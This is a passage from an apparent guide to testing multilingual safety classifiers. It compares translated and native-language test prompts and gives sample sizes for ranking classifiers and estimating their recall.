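| Setting a threshold | Native text, both harmful and harmless |
| Stating how much harm a classifier will miss | Native text |
| Testing for local taboos, scams or slang | Native text |
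| Looking for unknown weaknesses | Native text from several sources |

The 5-point margin comes from a single benchmark with clear-cut prompts, so it is only a rough guide. A translated test used to rank classifiers also needs harmless items.

The native sample can be fairly small if every candidate classifies the same prompts. About 120 harmful prompts, with a similar number of harmless ones, can be enough to detect a 10-point difference in recall. If the native sample clearly reverses the ranking from the translated test, the tester should follow the native result. If it shows no clear difference between the classifiers, the tester can collect more native text or choose on other grounds, such as cost or speed.

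Estimating recall takes more prompts than detecting a large difference between two classifiers. If the true recall is near 50%, estimating it with a margin of error of 5 points takes about 385 independent harmful prompts in each language. A company that can't collect that many can still use a translated test to choose a classifier, but it shouldn't present recall on that test as the share of harmful messages the classifier will catch.
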